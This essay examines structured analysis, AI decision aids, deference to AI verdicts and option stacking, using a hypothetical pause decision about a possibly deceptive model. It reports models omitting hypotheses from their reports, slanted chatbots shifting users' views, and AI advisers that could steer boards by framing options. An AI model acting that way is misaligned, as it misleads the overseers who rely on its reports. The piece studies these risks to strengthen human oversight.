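Worryingly, nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, whereas all 16 of the others were consistent. Only five followed the rule of counting only contradictions. Most of the rest also counted support, which was arguably wiser than what they had been taught, but a reader who assumed that they had used ACH would have misunderstood how they reached their answer. A reader who trusted a conclusion because it came with a matrix could have been misled, though adding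 up the columns would have exposed the problem.

Practice inside the agencies seems similar. When Artner and colleagues reviewed a small sample of American intelligence papers, the minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, but the logic behind the techniques was not always clear. Many analysts told them that the techniques took too long for urgent work. Asking analysts to explain more of their reasoning may help. In 2015 Pradeep Murukannaiah and his colleagues had 20 students use either ACH or a version that also required them to record their premises and answer critical questions. Students who used the fuller version stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was easier to reproduce.

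Being able to check the analysis matters a good deal for decisions like the pause question, because nobody will find out later whether the decision was right. A company might reasonably accept slightly less accurate estimates in exchange for reasoning its board can examine. But readers can only check what the analysis includes, so the chief executive can reject a score of −2 but will probably not notice that a fourth column is missing.

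### Language models with the analyst's toolkit

Language models can now run these procedures themselves, with mixed results. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang et al., 2026) introduced HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases made by removing the conclusions from finished documents such as accident reports, research papers and accounts of computer failures. Fifteen models had to propose hypotheses worth investigating, first directly and then with a library of 12 structured techniques that included ACH. Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, and the team converted the results into chess-style ratings. Human experts who judged 1,500 of the comparisons ranked the models in almost the same order.

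| Model | Rating without techniques | Rating with techniques | Change | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,308 | 1,396 | +88 | 12% → 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,623 | 1,629 | +6 | 71% → 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,537 | 1,493 | −44 | 48% → 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,643 | 1,586 | −58 | 72% → 57% |

Nine models improved with the techniques and six got worse, mostly by small amounts. Karvetski and Mandel had suggested that ACH might hurt the best human analysts most, by drawing their attention from the problem to the procedure. Among the AI models, how much a model gained was almost unrelated to how good it was.

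The kind of case seems to matter more. In the 103 safety investigations, which resemble the pause question most closely, 12 of the 15 models did better with the techniques. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 9 points on these, compared with 75 to 129 in each of the three scientific fields. The scientific cases required a single hypothesis, while the investigations allowed several, so the techniques may help most when the task is to keep several explanations open.

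Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' working and found a problem they call "candidate compression", in which a model generates several plausible explanations but leaves some of them out of its final answer. In the pause question, the model could consider "test artefact" at first and then omit it from the report, so the chief executive would not know to ask about it. A company can guard against this by requiring the AI to list every hypothesis it considered and explain why it dropped any of them.

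Stronger models have since replaced the ones in this experiment. The ratings also measure how good a set of hypotheses looked to a judge, not whether anyone found the true cause.

### When the AI fills in the matrix

An AI could avoid some of the trained analysts' mistakes, since it can apply the same rule to every row and add up the columns correctly. But it could still settle on an answer first and then choose ratings to match. One way to test for this is to change an important rating, give the matrix to the AI in a new conversation, and ask for its conclusion. If the new rating should change the ranking but the AI's conclusion stays the same, the matrix had little effect on the answer.

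The ratings may also depend on what the person asking appears to believe. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that, among 14 leading models tested, those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most easily pushed towards different ones. A chief executive who writes "I assume this is just a bug" is pushing the model towards that conclusion, perhaps without meaning to. The safety team could submit the same findings twice, once with that remark and once with "I'm afraid it's lying to us", and compare the two matrices to see which ratings depend on the remark as well as the evidence.

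Heuer meant his procedure to discipline the thinking of the person who fills in the matrix. To rate a finding against an explanation you dislike, you have to ask what you would expect to see if that explanation were true. Somebody who receives 15 finished ratings can skip that question, and a neat table may make the matter look more settled than it is. None of these experiments gave people a matrix that an AI had completed, so it is unclear how many would check it. It may be few, since when Maegherman and her colleagues trained a group of law students in ACH in 2020, only about a third reported using the matrix at all.

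The AI could instead change each rating in turn to find the few that would alter the ranking, then leave those cells blank. The chief executive and the head of safety would fill them in separately before seeing the AI's ratings, then discuss any disagreements. One blank would be the cell for deception and the reworded task, because that rating depends on whether the new wording looked like a test. The people who wrote it may know things about this that the AI doesn't.

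## Does leaving out the verdict reduce deference?

Leaving cells of a worksheet blank is useful only if people who have not seen the AI's answer work out their own. Supporters of decision maps expect them to, because a chief executive who receives evidence about the model's odd behaviour but no recommendation has nothing to copy. Critics expect the chief executive to take longer, make more mistakes, and quite possibly still defer to the AI by following whichever option the evidence seems to favour.

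Experimenters have tested these expectations, nearly always on lay people and on problems with known answers.

### Similar accuracy, less evidence

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Miller also proposed evaluative AI. Each participant looked at 20 sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. The sets included misleading words, and participants got feedback on only the first ten sets. GPT-4 had prepared the advice in advance, and 70% of it was right. One group worked without AI, and the other four saw the formats below. The right-hand column shows how much each format changed the amount of evidence people required before saying a theme was present.

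| Format | Change in threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

All five groups were about equally accurate on these puzzles, contrary to what the critics expected. As the critics did expect, people who had evidence without a recommendation took longer to decide, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 seconds for those who had only a recommendation.

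The threshold comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the hit rate, here the share of real themes that a person reports, and F the false alarm rate, the share of absent themes that the person reports anyway. The function Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The two measures are:

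d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means the person is better at telling real themes from absent ones. A lower c means the person says yes on weaker evidence.

Suppose two reviewers at the AI company judge which of many models are deceptive. The first catches 80% of the deceptive models and wrongly accuses 20% of the honest ones, so her d′ is 1.68 and her c is 0. The second catches 90% and wrongly accuses 35%, so his d′ is 1.67 and his c is −0.45. They tell deceptive and honest models apart about equally well, but he needs less evidence to accuse a model.

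Which reviewer is better depends on a value judgment about how bad it is to miss a deceptive model compared with pausing needlessly. Among 100 models of which ten are deceptive, he would catch one more than she would, and wrongly flag 13 or 14 more. The company should prefer him if missing a deceptive model is as bad as 20 needless pauses, but her if it is only as bad as eight. A format that shifts a reviewer's threshold therefore changes this value judgment in practice, even though nobody has discussed it.

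In Benk and Miller's experiment, a recommendation made people readier to say yes, and an explanation made them readier still. In both of those groups, the threshold for saying yes was also lower in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten, which was not true of people who had only evidence. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different. A recommendation might therefore shift an interpretability researcher's threshold as easily as a novice's, though skill at word puzzles is weak evidence about other kinds of expertise.

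The result is less damning than the word "bias" in the title implies. Participants without AI were extremely cautious, with a c of about 1.16. At that level, someone with a d′ of 1 (a figure assumed for illustration) would spot only 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly report 5% of those that were absent. The shift in the explanation group would raise those figures to 37% and 9%. If half the puzzles contained the theme, that person would get slightly more answers right, so the recommendations may have corrected excessive caution.

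It is also uncertain whether a bare recommendation and bare evidence differ in their effect. Benk and Miller compared each with the group that had no AI, and the gap between −0.19 and −0.09 is small enough to be chance. The gap between −0.34 and −0.09 is harder to attribute to chance. They also measured how readily people said yes, which doesn't by itself show whether people said yes because the AI had.

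### House prices and incomes

Le and colleagues measured agreement with the AI directly. They asked 302 people to classify 12 houses as low, medium or high priced, and chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about six of them. One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price categories, also without the answer.

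| Result | Answer and its evidence | Same evidence, answer removed | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

This is the best result so far for leaving out the verdict. Agreement with wrong answers fell by about 20 points, the error score improved, and people took no longer. The middle column shows the risk of simply deleting the last sentence of an AI's report. Those participants often could not tell which price the evidence was meant to support, so they ignored it and relied on what they already believed about houses.

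The 53% must include some mistakes that people made by themselves, since that group never saw the AI's answer, but without an unaided group there is no way to know how many. Other mistakes came from following the evidence. For one expensive house, the evidence for a medium price was entirely positive and the evidence against a high price was strong, and everyone chose medium. A decision map with faulty evidence could mislead a chief executive as much as a wrong verdict could.

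Whether to leave out the verdict then depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the percentages in the table held for any AI, and let a be the share of cases in which it is right. Replacing the answer with evidence on all three prices costs 6.6 points of accuracy in those cases. In the rest it gains at most 20.6 points, because somebody who avoids the AI's mistake can still make a different one. Leaving out the answer can therefore improve accuracy only if:

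20.6(1 − a) > 6.6a

which means that the AI must be right less than about 76% of the time. People would probably do better with the verdict if the AI were right nine times in ten. For a narrow question on which an AI has a long and excellent record, such as whether a piece of code contains a known flaw, the house-price results favour giving the answer. Nobody knows the AI's accuracy on questions like whether to pause.

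Kornowicz reported a much less encouraging test in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (November 2024). He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Those who saw only the AI's estimate had the best average score, and those who could click to see evidence for and against had the worst, but the differences between the five groups could easily be due to chance. Evidence slowed people down, from 41 seconds per case with the AI's estimate alone to 52 with clickable evidence and 56 with evidence that was always visible.

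The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sort a house into one of three price bands | Estimate the chance that a person earns above the median |
| Facts about each case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per participant | 12 | 4 |
| Evidence in the main evidence group | Always visible, as charts | Behind two buttons, as charts and text |
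| AI accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |

Only 57 of the 91 people who had to press buttons to see the evidence opened it in every round. But the buttons probably explain little of the lack of a clear benefit, because another group had the same evidence on the screen throughout and did not reliably do better than people with no AI. The AI's accuracy is a more promising explanation. Kornowicz's AI was 75% accurate, almost exactly the break-even point, so based on the house-price figures we would expect little or no benefit. The measure was also noisy, because each person made only four estimates.

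Kornowicz did not count how often people followed wrong advice, so leaving out the estimate could have reduced deference without improving the average score. But he found little sign that omitting it made people think harder about the case. When he asked people afterwards how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the 20 facts, compared with 2.0 for those with the AI's estimate and 1.6 for those with clickable evidence. They may have let the AI choose the important facts for them, and a strategic adviser can do the most damage at that step.

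### What explanations add

Many designers keep the verdict and hope that an explanation will let people catch its mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this on hard visual puzzles, which asked people to find the missing panel in a pattern. The AI solved about 60% of them. People working alone solved 24.6%, while those who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what came with it. Adding written explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the answer gave no detectable benefit, though with 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a small one. In a separate test, 27 people saw the answer first and the explanation afterwards. The explanation raised their confidence but did not change their accuracy.

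Cohen and colleagues got a very different result on logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also read its explanation were right 72.5% of the time, above the AI's 60%. They found the correct answer in almost half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

A likely reason is the effort of checking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, totalling 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A reader can often find the gap in a written argument without being able to construct a better one, while checking a description of a visual pattern may take as long as solving the puzzle. A chief executive can check a log entry in a minute, but she has no quick way to check an AI's account of what a deceptive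 model would do next.

The tone of an explanation also affects how often people follow AI advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned above a certain income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style of explanation changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. The neutral explanations that chatbots usually write may therefore be riskier than overtly persuasive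 ones.

Putting the underlying evidence beside the verdict looks more useful. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents they could open on the same screen. Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, regardless of the type of explanation. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decision more often than anything else, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to evidence on other sites, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time.

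Explanations seem to have partly replaced reading the documents. Of the participants who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Participants who didn't use the verdict could choose to "do more research", an easy alternative that a minister who has to vote in the morning doesn't have. Warren and colleagues also offered the documents to everyone, so they cannot say how much the documents reduced over-reliance. Still, it is easy to show the evidence alongside the AI's claim. If the AI says that monitoring caught 97% of planted deceptions, the test results should be on the same page.

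### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments forced people to choose an answer. But on the pause question, it may be that nobody yet knows whether the model is deceptive, and a company that admits this can order another test. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how an AI's answer affects people's willingness to admit they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong.

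In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Without a reward for accuracy, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% of those without it, so they must have given up some answers they would have got right alone. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

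Small payments helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right. In two of the three experiments with payments, people with AI also declined to answer somewhat more often, though still far less often than people without it. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen unasked, only 1% declined without payments and 7% with them. An AI that gives a verdict unasked could therefore remove a chief executive's doubts before she has expressed them.

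These experiments show how much damage bad advice can do, but provide little evidence about the effects of good advice. If the AI had usually been right, it would have been sensible for participants to answer more questions. The AI also always offered an answer, and Marcoccia and colleagues had no group that received evidence instead. It is unclear whether a decision map would preserve people's willingness to say "I don't know", or whether a verdict such as "I can't tell, and here is the test that would settle it" would do so equally well.

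### Deciding first and seeing the verdict last

A company may be able to keep the benefits of the verdict by changing when people see it. *Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick judgment so that a person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. With an AI adviser, the person might have to give an answer before seeing the AI's, ask to see the AI's answer, or wait 30 seconds for it.

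The evidence is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*, such designs have reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations have when people make a single decision. But three of them failed in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, particularly among people who do not much enjoy thinking hard. Deciding first can also make experts too reluctant to change their minds. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who had already given an opinion made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

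The order of information has a large effect even when people don't have to commit to a judgment. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews. The summary moved people's opinions by an estimated 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them, so a chief executive who says the AI's view barely influenced her may be mistaken.

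Negative summaries influenced people more than positive ones, and the difference was greatest when the summary came first. If the same holds for safety advice, an opening line that warns of deception will influence people more than one that reassures them. The task, shopping for a friend's dog leash, is very different from deciding whether to stop a training run. But showing the evidence before the verdict has no downside, and the finding is a reason to resist the "bottom line up front" convention when the bottom line comes from an AI.

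In the experiment closest to a real emergency, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 trauma specialists to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians worked through 12 cases under time pressure, some without AI, some with a display that organised the patient's information, and some with that display plus a recommendation at the end. Their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the information and recommendation as with no AI. With the information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, which could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of support could also be chance, so the experiment does not prove that the recommendation caused the improvement. Neither kind slowed the clinicians down.

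A quarter of the recommendations were wrong, but these did surprisingly little harm. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation before finishing in 71 decisions, and they switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only two. Most had made up their minds before the recommendation appeared, which also limited the benefit of correct recommendations. After seeing a correct recommendation, clinicians kept a wrong answer in 51 decisions and corrected it in 15. A third of the correct recommendations arrived after the clinician had moved on to the next patient.

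Showing the verdict last thus seems to reduce over-reliance among experts but increase under-reliance. One surgeon who distrusted the system objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data", an objection that applies even more strongly to the pause question. If the AI held back its recommendation until each director had written down a provisional decision, those decisions would at least show what the directors value before the AI could influence them. The directors should write privately, since somebody who has already argued in front of colleagues for continuing will find it harder to change sides.

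### Making people write down why

A company can also show the verdict immediately and require a written reason for accepting or rejecting it. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tried this in a university data science course. Students drafted a research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had planted flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 others also had to justify each choice.

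Students who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while those who also had to justify their choices accepted 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions was 81% without justification and 86% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. If accepting a sound suggestion counts as a hit and accepting a flawed one as a false alarm, these averages give a d′ of about 0.5 without justification and 1.3 with it. The students who justified their choices were better at telling good advice from bad. If they had just been more reluctant to accept suggestions in general, they would have accepted fewer sound ones too.

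This is a better result than most experiments on explanations have produced, and the students were working on their own proposals rather than on trivia. But many of the justifications were shallow. Students wrote "stronger evidence" or "worth adding" about suggestions that were plainly wrong, and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting several in a row. A chief executive could likewise meet the requirement by writing "I accept the recommendation because the risk is serious" without examining the recommendation. Slowing down may also have helped the students more than the writing did, and the planted flaws were ones that a careful student could find.

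For the pause question, the AI could make a narrower demand that would be harder to satisfy with a stock phrase. It could ask the chief executive to name the finding that most supports its recommendation, and to say whether she would still accept the recommendation if that finding turned out to be a logging bug. An assistant or a second AI could check that the finding exists and that she has understood it correctly.

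### An experiment on strategic decisions

None of these experiments involved a decision like the one about pausing. Researchers could measure deference in such a decision, without knowing which choice is correct, by assigning the AI's verdict at random. They would give officials and laboratory managers the same case file. Half would read a recommendation to pause and half a recommendation to continue, each with the best honest reasons the AI could find. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second chose to pause, the verdict would have moved decisions by 40 percentage points.

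Participants without a verdict would need a comparable test, because evidence, like a verdict, can favour one option. The researchers could tell the AI to prefer pausing for half the decision maps and continuing for the other half, and ask it not to reveal its preference in the maps. If participants' decisions still differed by 40 points between the two halves, leaving out the verdict would have hidden the AI's influence without reducing it. A difference of 20 points would mean that leaving out the verdict had halved that influence.

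A third group should record a provisional decision before seeing the verdict, a fourth should see the verdict first and justify accepting or rejecting it, and a fifth should work without AI. Each file should also contain claims that participants can check against the documents, including a few false ones. Counting the false claims each group accepts and the true ones it rejects would give d′ and c for the factual part of the decision. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which claims were made up.

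By the usual statistical standards, telling a 40-point effect from a 20-point one would take about 700 decisions in the verdict-first and decision-map groups together. About 90 people could supply these by making eight decisions each, though somewhat more people would be needed if each person's decisions tend to be similar. Recruiting them would be difficult but possible, since national security professionals have already taken part in survey experiments on how advisers should state probabilities.

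Supporters of leaving out the verdict would be right if the decision maps moved people much less than the verdicts did, without causing them to miss more false claims or take far longer. If the maps' hidden preferences moved people as much as the verdicts did, the critics would be right. The dispute would matter less if participants who decided before seeing the verdict changed their minds when its reasons were sound, but rarely when the reasons rested on a false claim. A company would then have little to gain by withholding the verdict.

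## Can an options paper be neutral?

An AI that withholds its verdict can still influence a decision through the options it lists. *Option stacking* means choosing, wording or ordering the options so that one looks like the only sensible choice. Every sentence in a stacked list can be true, and the writer may not realise that it favours one option.

Suppose an adviser wants the chief executive to choose the 90-day pause. The adviser can leave out the offer to pause jointly with the rivals, which the chief executive might like better. Placing the pause between "continue with no monitoring" and "abandon the model" makes it look moderate, and listing it first puts it where the reader is most attentive. "Safety pause" sounds better than "three-month shutdown". If the pause comes with a budget and a timetable while the other options get a line each, it will look like the only one anyone has thought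 through. The adviser can compare the options on safety and public trust but not on the company's lead. Finally, the adviser can make the pause the default by writing, "Unless you object by Friday, training will stop."

Anyone who writes a list of options has to make most of these choices. A pause could last any number of days, so the writer has to leave out nearly all the possible lengths, and some option has to come first. No options paper is strictly neutral, then, but some lean much more than others, and readers can learn to notice when one does.

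### Vietnam, November 1964

Around his re-election in November 1964, President Johnson had a working group of officials re-examine American policy in Vietnam and bring him alternatives. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that autumn's planning describes an October paper with five options. One was to continue present policies, and another was to put systematic military pressure on North Vietnam. The other three involved negotiation: tolerating talks among the Vietnamese, taking a negotiating initiative, or threatening force and then negotiating.

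By mid-November the five had become three, and one of the three changed in the course of a single meeting. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Johnson on 19 November that the first alternative was a negotiated settlement "on any basis obtainable". Johnson asked to hear the three again. This time William Bundy, who chaired the working group, described them:

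| Option | William Bundy's version |
|---|---|
| A | Continue as at present, with reprisals for any further spectacular attacks |
| B | A "hard/fast squeeze": attacks of increasing intensity on the North, with negotiation not the immediate goal |
| C | A "slow, controlled squeeze" on the North to bring about negotiations |

The settlement option was gone, and the record contains no objection to the switch. McGeorge Bundy, William's brother and Johnson's national security adviser, did point out that work had not advanced on the case for negotiating and withdrawing. The others replied that George Ball had made some progress on it, though he had been busy with other assignments. The planners were leaning towards C, and work on B was well advanced. Rusk promised Johnson that no option would gain "irresistible momentum", but a paper Ball was writing alone and part-time was unlikely to compete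 with plans that whole staffs were developing.

The surviving options also grew more alike. The Defense Department's secret history of the war, *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, describes how A gained some low-level pressure on the North, B effectively lost its negotiations, and C became tougher until it resembled the original B. By the end of the month, all three involved more pressure on the North and terms for talks that the history calls "entirely unrealistic". It concludes that the process ruled out "any real Presidential choice among viable options". On 1 December, Johnson approved the first phase of a compromise plan and accepted in principle the second, an escalating air campaign.

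William Bundy and John McNaughton of the Defense Department drafted the options paper, according to the State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*, but it would be too simple to say that Bundy rigged the list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's representative had attacked the fallback positions until the group played them down. The *Pentagon Papers* also say the White House was probably giving guidance, in which case the group may have dropped options it expected Johnson to reject. The sources disagree about which option the group favoured. The history's chronology has the group preferring B on 17 November, two days before the planners were supposedly leaning towards C. The range of options still narrowed, and an AI could narrow a list in the same way, without any plan to steer the decision, if it inferred from a remark about "safety culture" that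 a chief executive didn't want to pause.

The slant is easier to see in a memorandum from the following summer, *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, in which McNamara gave the president three courses. The first was to "cut our losses and withdraw". The second was to keep "holding on and playing for the breaks" in a position that would probably grow weaker. The third was to expand the military pressure while making a vigorous effort to start negotiations, and it was the only one he went on to outline. The labels and the detail both favour the third course, but McNamara openly recommended it, so Johnson could at least see that the list favoured it.

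### Kissinger's complaint

Henry Kissinger objected to papers of this kind in a plan for the National Security Council that he sent to President-elect Nixon on 27 December 1968. The State Department later printed the plan in *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972*. Kissinger wrote that Council papers should offer a wide range of options and avoid "setting up extreme alternatives as straw men" beside the course their authors wanted. In his memoirs he joked that officials liked to offer a president nuclear war, the present policy or surrender. In the plan he also warned against any "compromise or consensus which hides alternatives", which describes November 1964 fairly well.

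The same plan put Kissinger in control of the options. As Nixon's national security adviser, he would set the council's agenda at the president's direction and in consultation with the secretary of state. He would chair the Review Group, which checked whether each paper included all the relevant alternatives. His staff would define the options sharply and write the first paper on Vietnam strategy, which the departments would see only afterwards. Until Nixon had decided which options to explore seriously, the staff could also study controversial subjects without worrying the departments. Nixon approved the plan but removed the director of central intelligence from the Review Group.

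Diplomats understood that they were losing influence, and argued that the State Department should take the lead in defining issues and bringing them to the president. Kissinger replied in January 1969 that departments had narrow interests, that diplomats were better at smoothing over differences than at planning, and that a president who wanted to control policy "must control the policy making machinery".

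Both sides had a point, since whoever wrote the options, whether a department or a White House adviser, could protect their own policy. Kissinger sensibly required that options be "politically and administratively feasible," but somebody still had to decide what was feasible. Elliot Richardson, the incoming under secretary of state, suggested that the secretary of state and Kissinger agree in advance on how to frame each issue, and that the council's staff still check for missing alternatives. A company that uses AI to write options papers could similarly have someone who does not answer to the paper's author check for missing alternatives.

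### How much an agenda is worth

*Agenda control* is political scientists' term for the power to decide which options other people choose among, and in what order. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, modelled how much this power can benefit whoever holds it. In their model, only a local committee, the "setter", can propose a budget, which residents accept or reject in a referendum. If they reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no spending.

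The model also fits a minister who is deciding how long companies must test an AI model before release. Suppose she wants 40 days, the current rule is 10, and she dislikes each day too many as much as each day too few. Her officials offer one alternative. The default is 30 days short of what she wants, so any proposal up to 70 days, which is 30 too long, is at least as good. An official who would like 90 days can propose 69 and expect her to agree, even though she would much prefer 40. When the default is below her ideal, the limit is:

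highest acceptable proposal = (2 × her ideal) − default

The official's power therefore depends on how bad the default is. With a default of 30 days the limit falls to 50, and with no testing requirement it rises to 80. Oregon's school budgets provide some evidence for this. Until 1987, school districts whose voters rejected a budget often fell back on very little money or none. For the next three years, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) found that this "safety net" sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets.

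Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law fixes the fallback. An official who writes an options paper can do more than the agenda setter in their model, because the official also describes the fallback. If the official persuades the minister that companies ignore the present rule and do no real testing, the limit rises from 70 days to 80.

Rosenthal himself wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Unlike the voters, the minister can ask, "What about 40?", which removes the official's advantage. Even a mediocre third option helps, since adding 20 days to the list lowers the limit to 60. But it is much harder to think of a missing way to license AI companies than a missing number, so whoever writes the list keeps more control over licensing choices.

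Boards are more vulnerable than single leaders because their members want different things. Suppose three directors rank the options like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Continue | Pause for 90 days | Offer a joint pause |
| Safety | Pause for 90 days | Offer a joint pause | Continue |
| Policy | Offer a joint pause | Continue | Pause for 90 days |

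Two of the three board members prefer continuing to pausing, two prefer pausing to a joint offer, and two prefer a joint offer to continuing. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. No voting order is neutral, because whoever writes the agenda can choose the result.

Charles Plott and Michael Levine had used agendas to steer their flying club towards the fleet of aircraft they wanted, and in 1978 they reported laboratory experiments on the idea. They paid students according to which option their committee chose, and different students earned more from different options. Each agenda divided the options into two sets. The committee voted for one set, divided it again, and continued until a single option remained. Plott and Levine expected some members to vote for the set containing their favourite option,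 others to avoid the set containing their least favourite, and others to compare the sets' average payoffs. They used these predictions to design agendas with different intended winners, and the committees mostly chose as intended. Unlike a company's directors, however, the students had little opportunity to compare preferences or rewrite the agenda.

A setter who can keep making proposals may be stronger still. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) model a setter who adapts each proposal to whatever passed last. She eventually gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, even though the voters see what she is doing. The proof assumes, roughly, that for any policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and some majority would prefer. This is plausible for a bill with many parts, where she can build a new majority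 for each change. The assumption fails for a single minister choosing a number of days, who will stop at 40.

### What lists do to their readers

These models assume that people know what they want, but in practice readers also respond to how a list is arranged. In a 2013 study of local elections in California, Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant found that candidates listed first on the ballot won about five percentage points more often than expected by chance. A minister with an hour to consider four options should be less sensitive to order than a voter reading a list of unfamiliar names, but may still be affected by it.

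A *decoy* is an option that is clearly worse than another option and makes that option look better. For example, "Pause for 90 days without extra staff for the safety team" could make a properly staffed pause look better. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated the effect in consumer choices in 1982. In 2014 Shane Frederick and his colleagues found that it mostly disappeared unless the options were described in bare numbers. Options papers are full of tables of scores, so this finding is less reassuring for their readers than for people choosing between real products.

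Recent research with chatbots has studied slanted content more than the layout of a list. In an experiment published in 2025, Jillian Fisher and her colleagues had about 300 American Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with a chatbot and then divide money between public services as if they were mayor. Some of the chatbots had a hidden liberal or conservative slant. People's opinions and budgets moved towards the slant, even when it went against their own party. The budget task is closer to governing than the tasks in most experiments on AI advice, because it has no right answer. But the participants were not mayors, and a chatbot that can argue back may persuade people more than a page of options would.

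### Three bills, listed twice

In early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Suppose a senator asks an AI for her options and receives this:

> FRONTIER is a weak bill with no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR is a balanced approval system. Developers would need permission before releasing an advanced model, which builds on the administration's current approach. Independent organisations would verify the models, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep stronger laws. SAFE would put government inspectors inside private companies, make developers liable for actions they never intended, and let officials limit how fast AI improves. Most of it would not start for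 18 months.

The facts are all in Hashim and colleagues' article, but hardly anyone could read the list and pick the first or third option. A fairer list would begin with what the bills have in common. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws alone. It would then answer the same questions about each bill:

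| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main safety rule | No binding federal standards | Approval before release | Government-set standards, with tests before internal or public use |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | The government could require them |
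| Backers from both parties | No | No | Yes, with one Republican |
| Best argument for it | Rules can adapt as the technology changes | One clear decision before the public is exposed | Covers models that companies use only internally |
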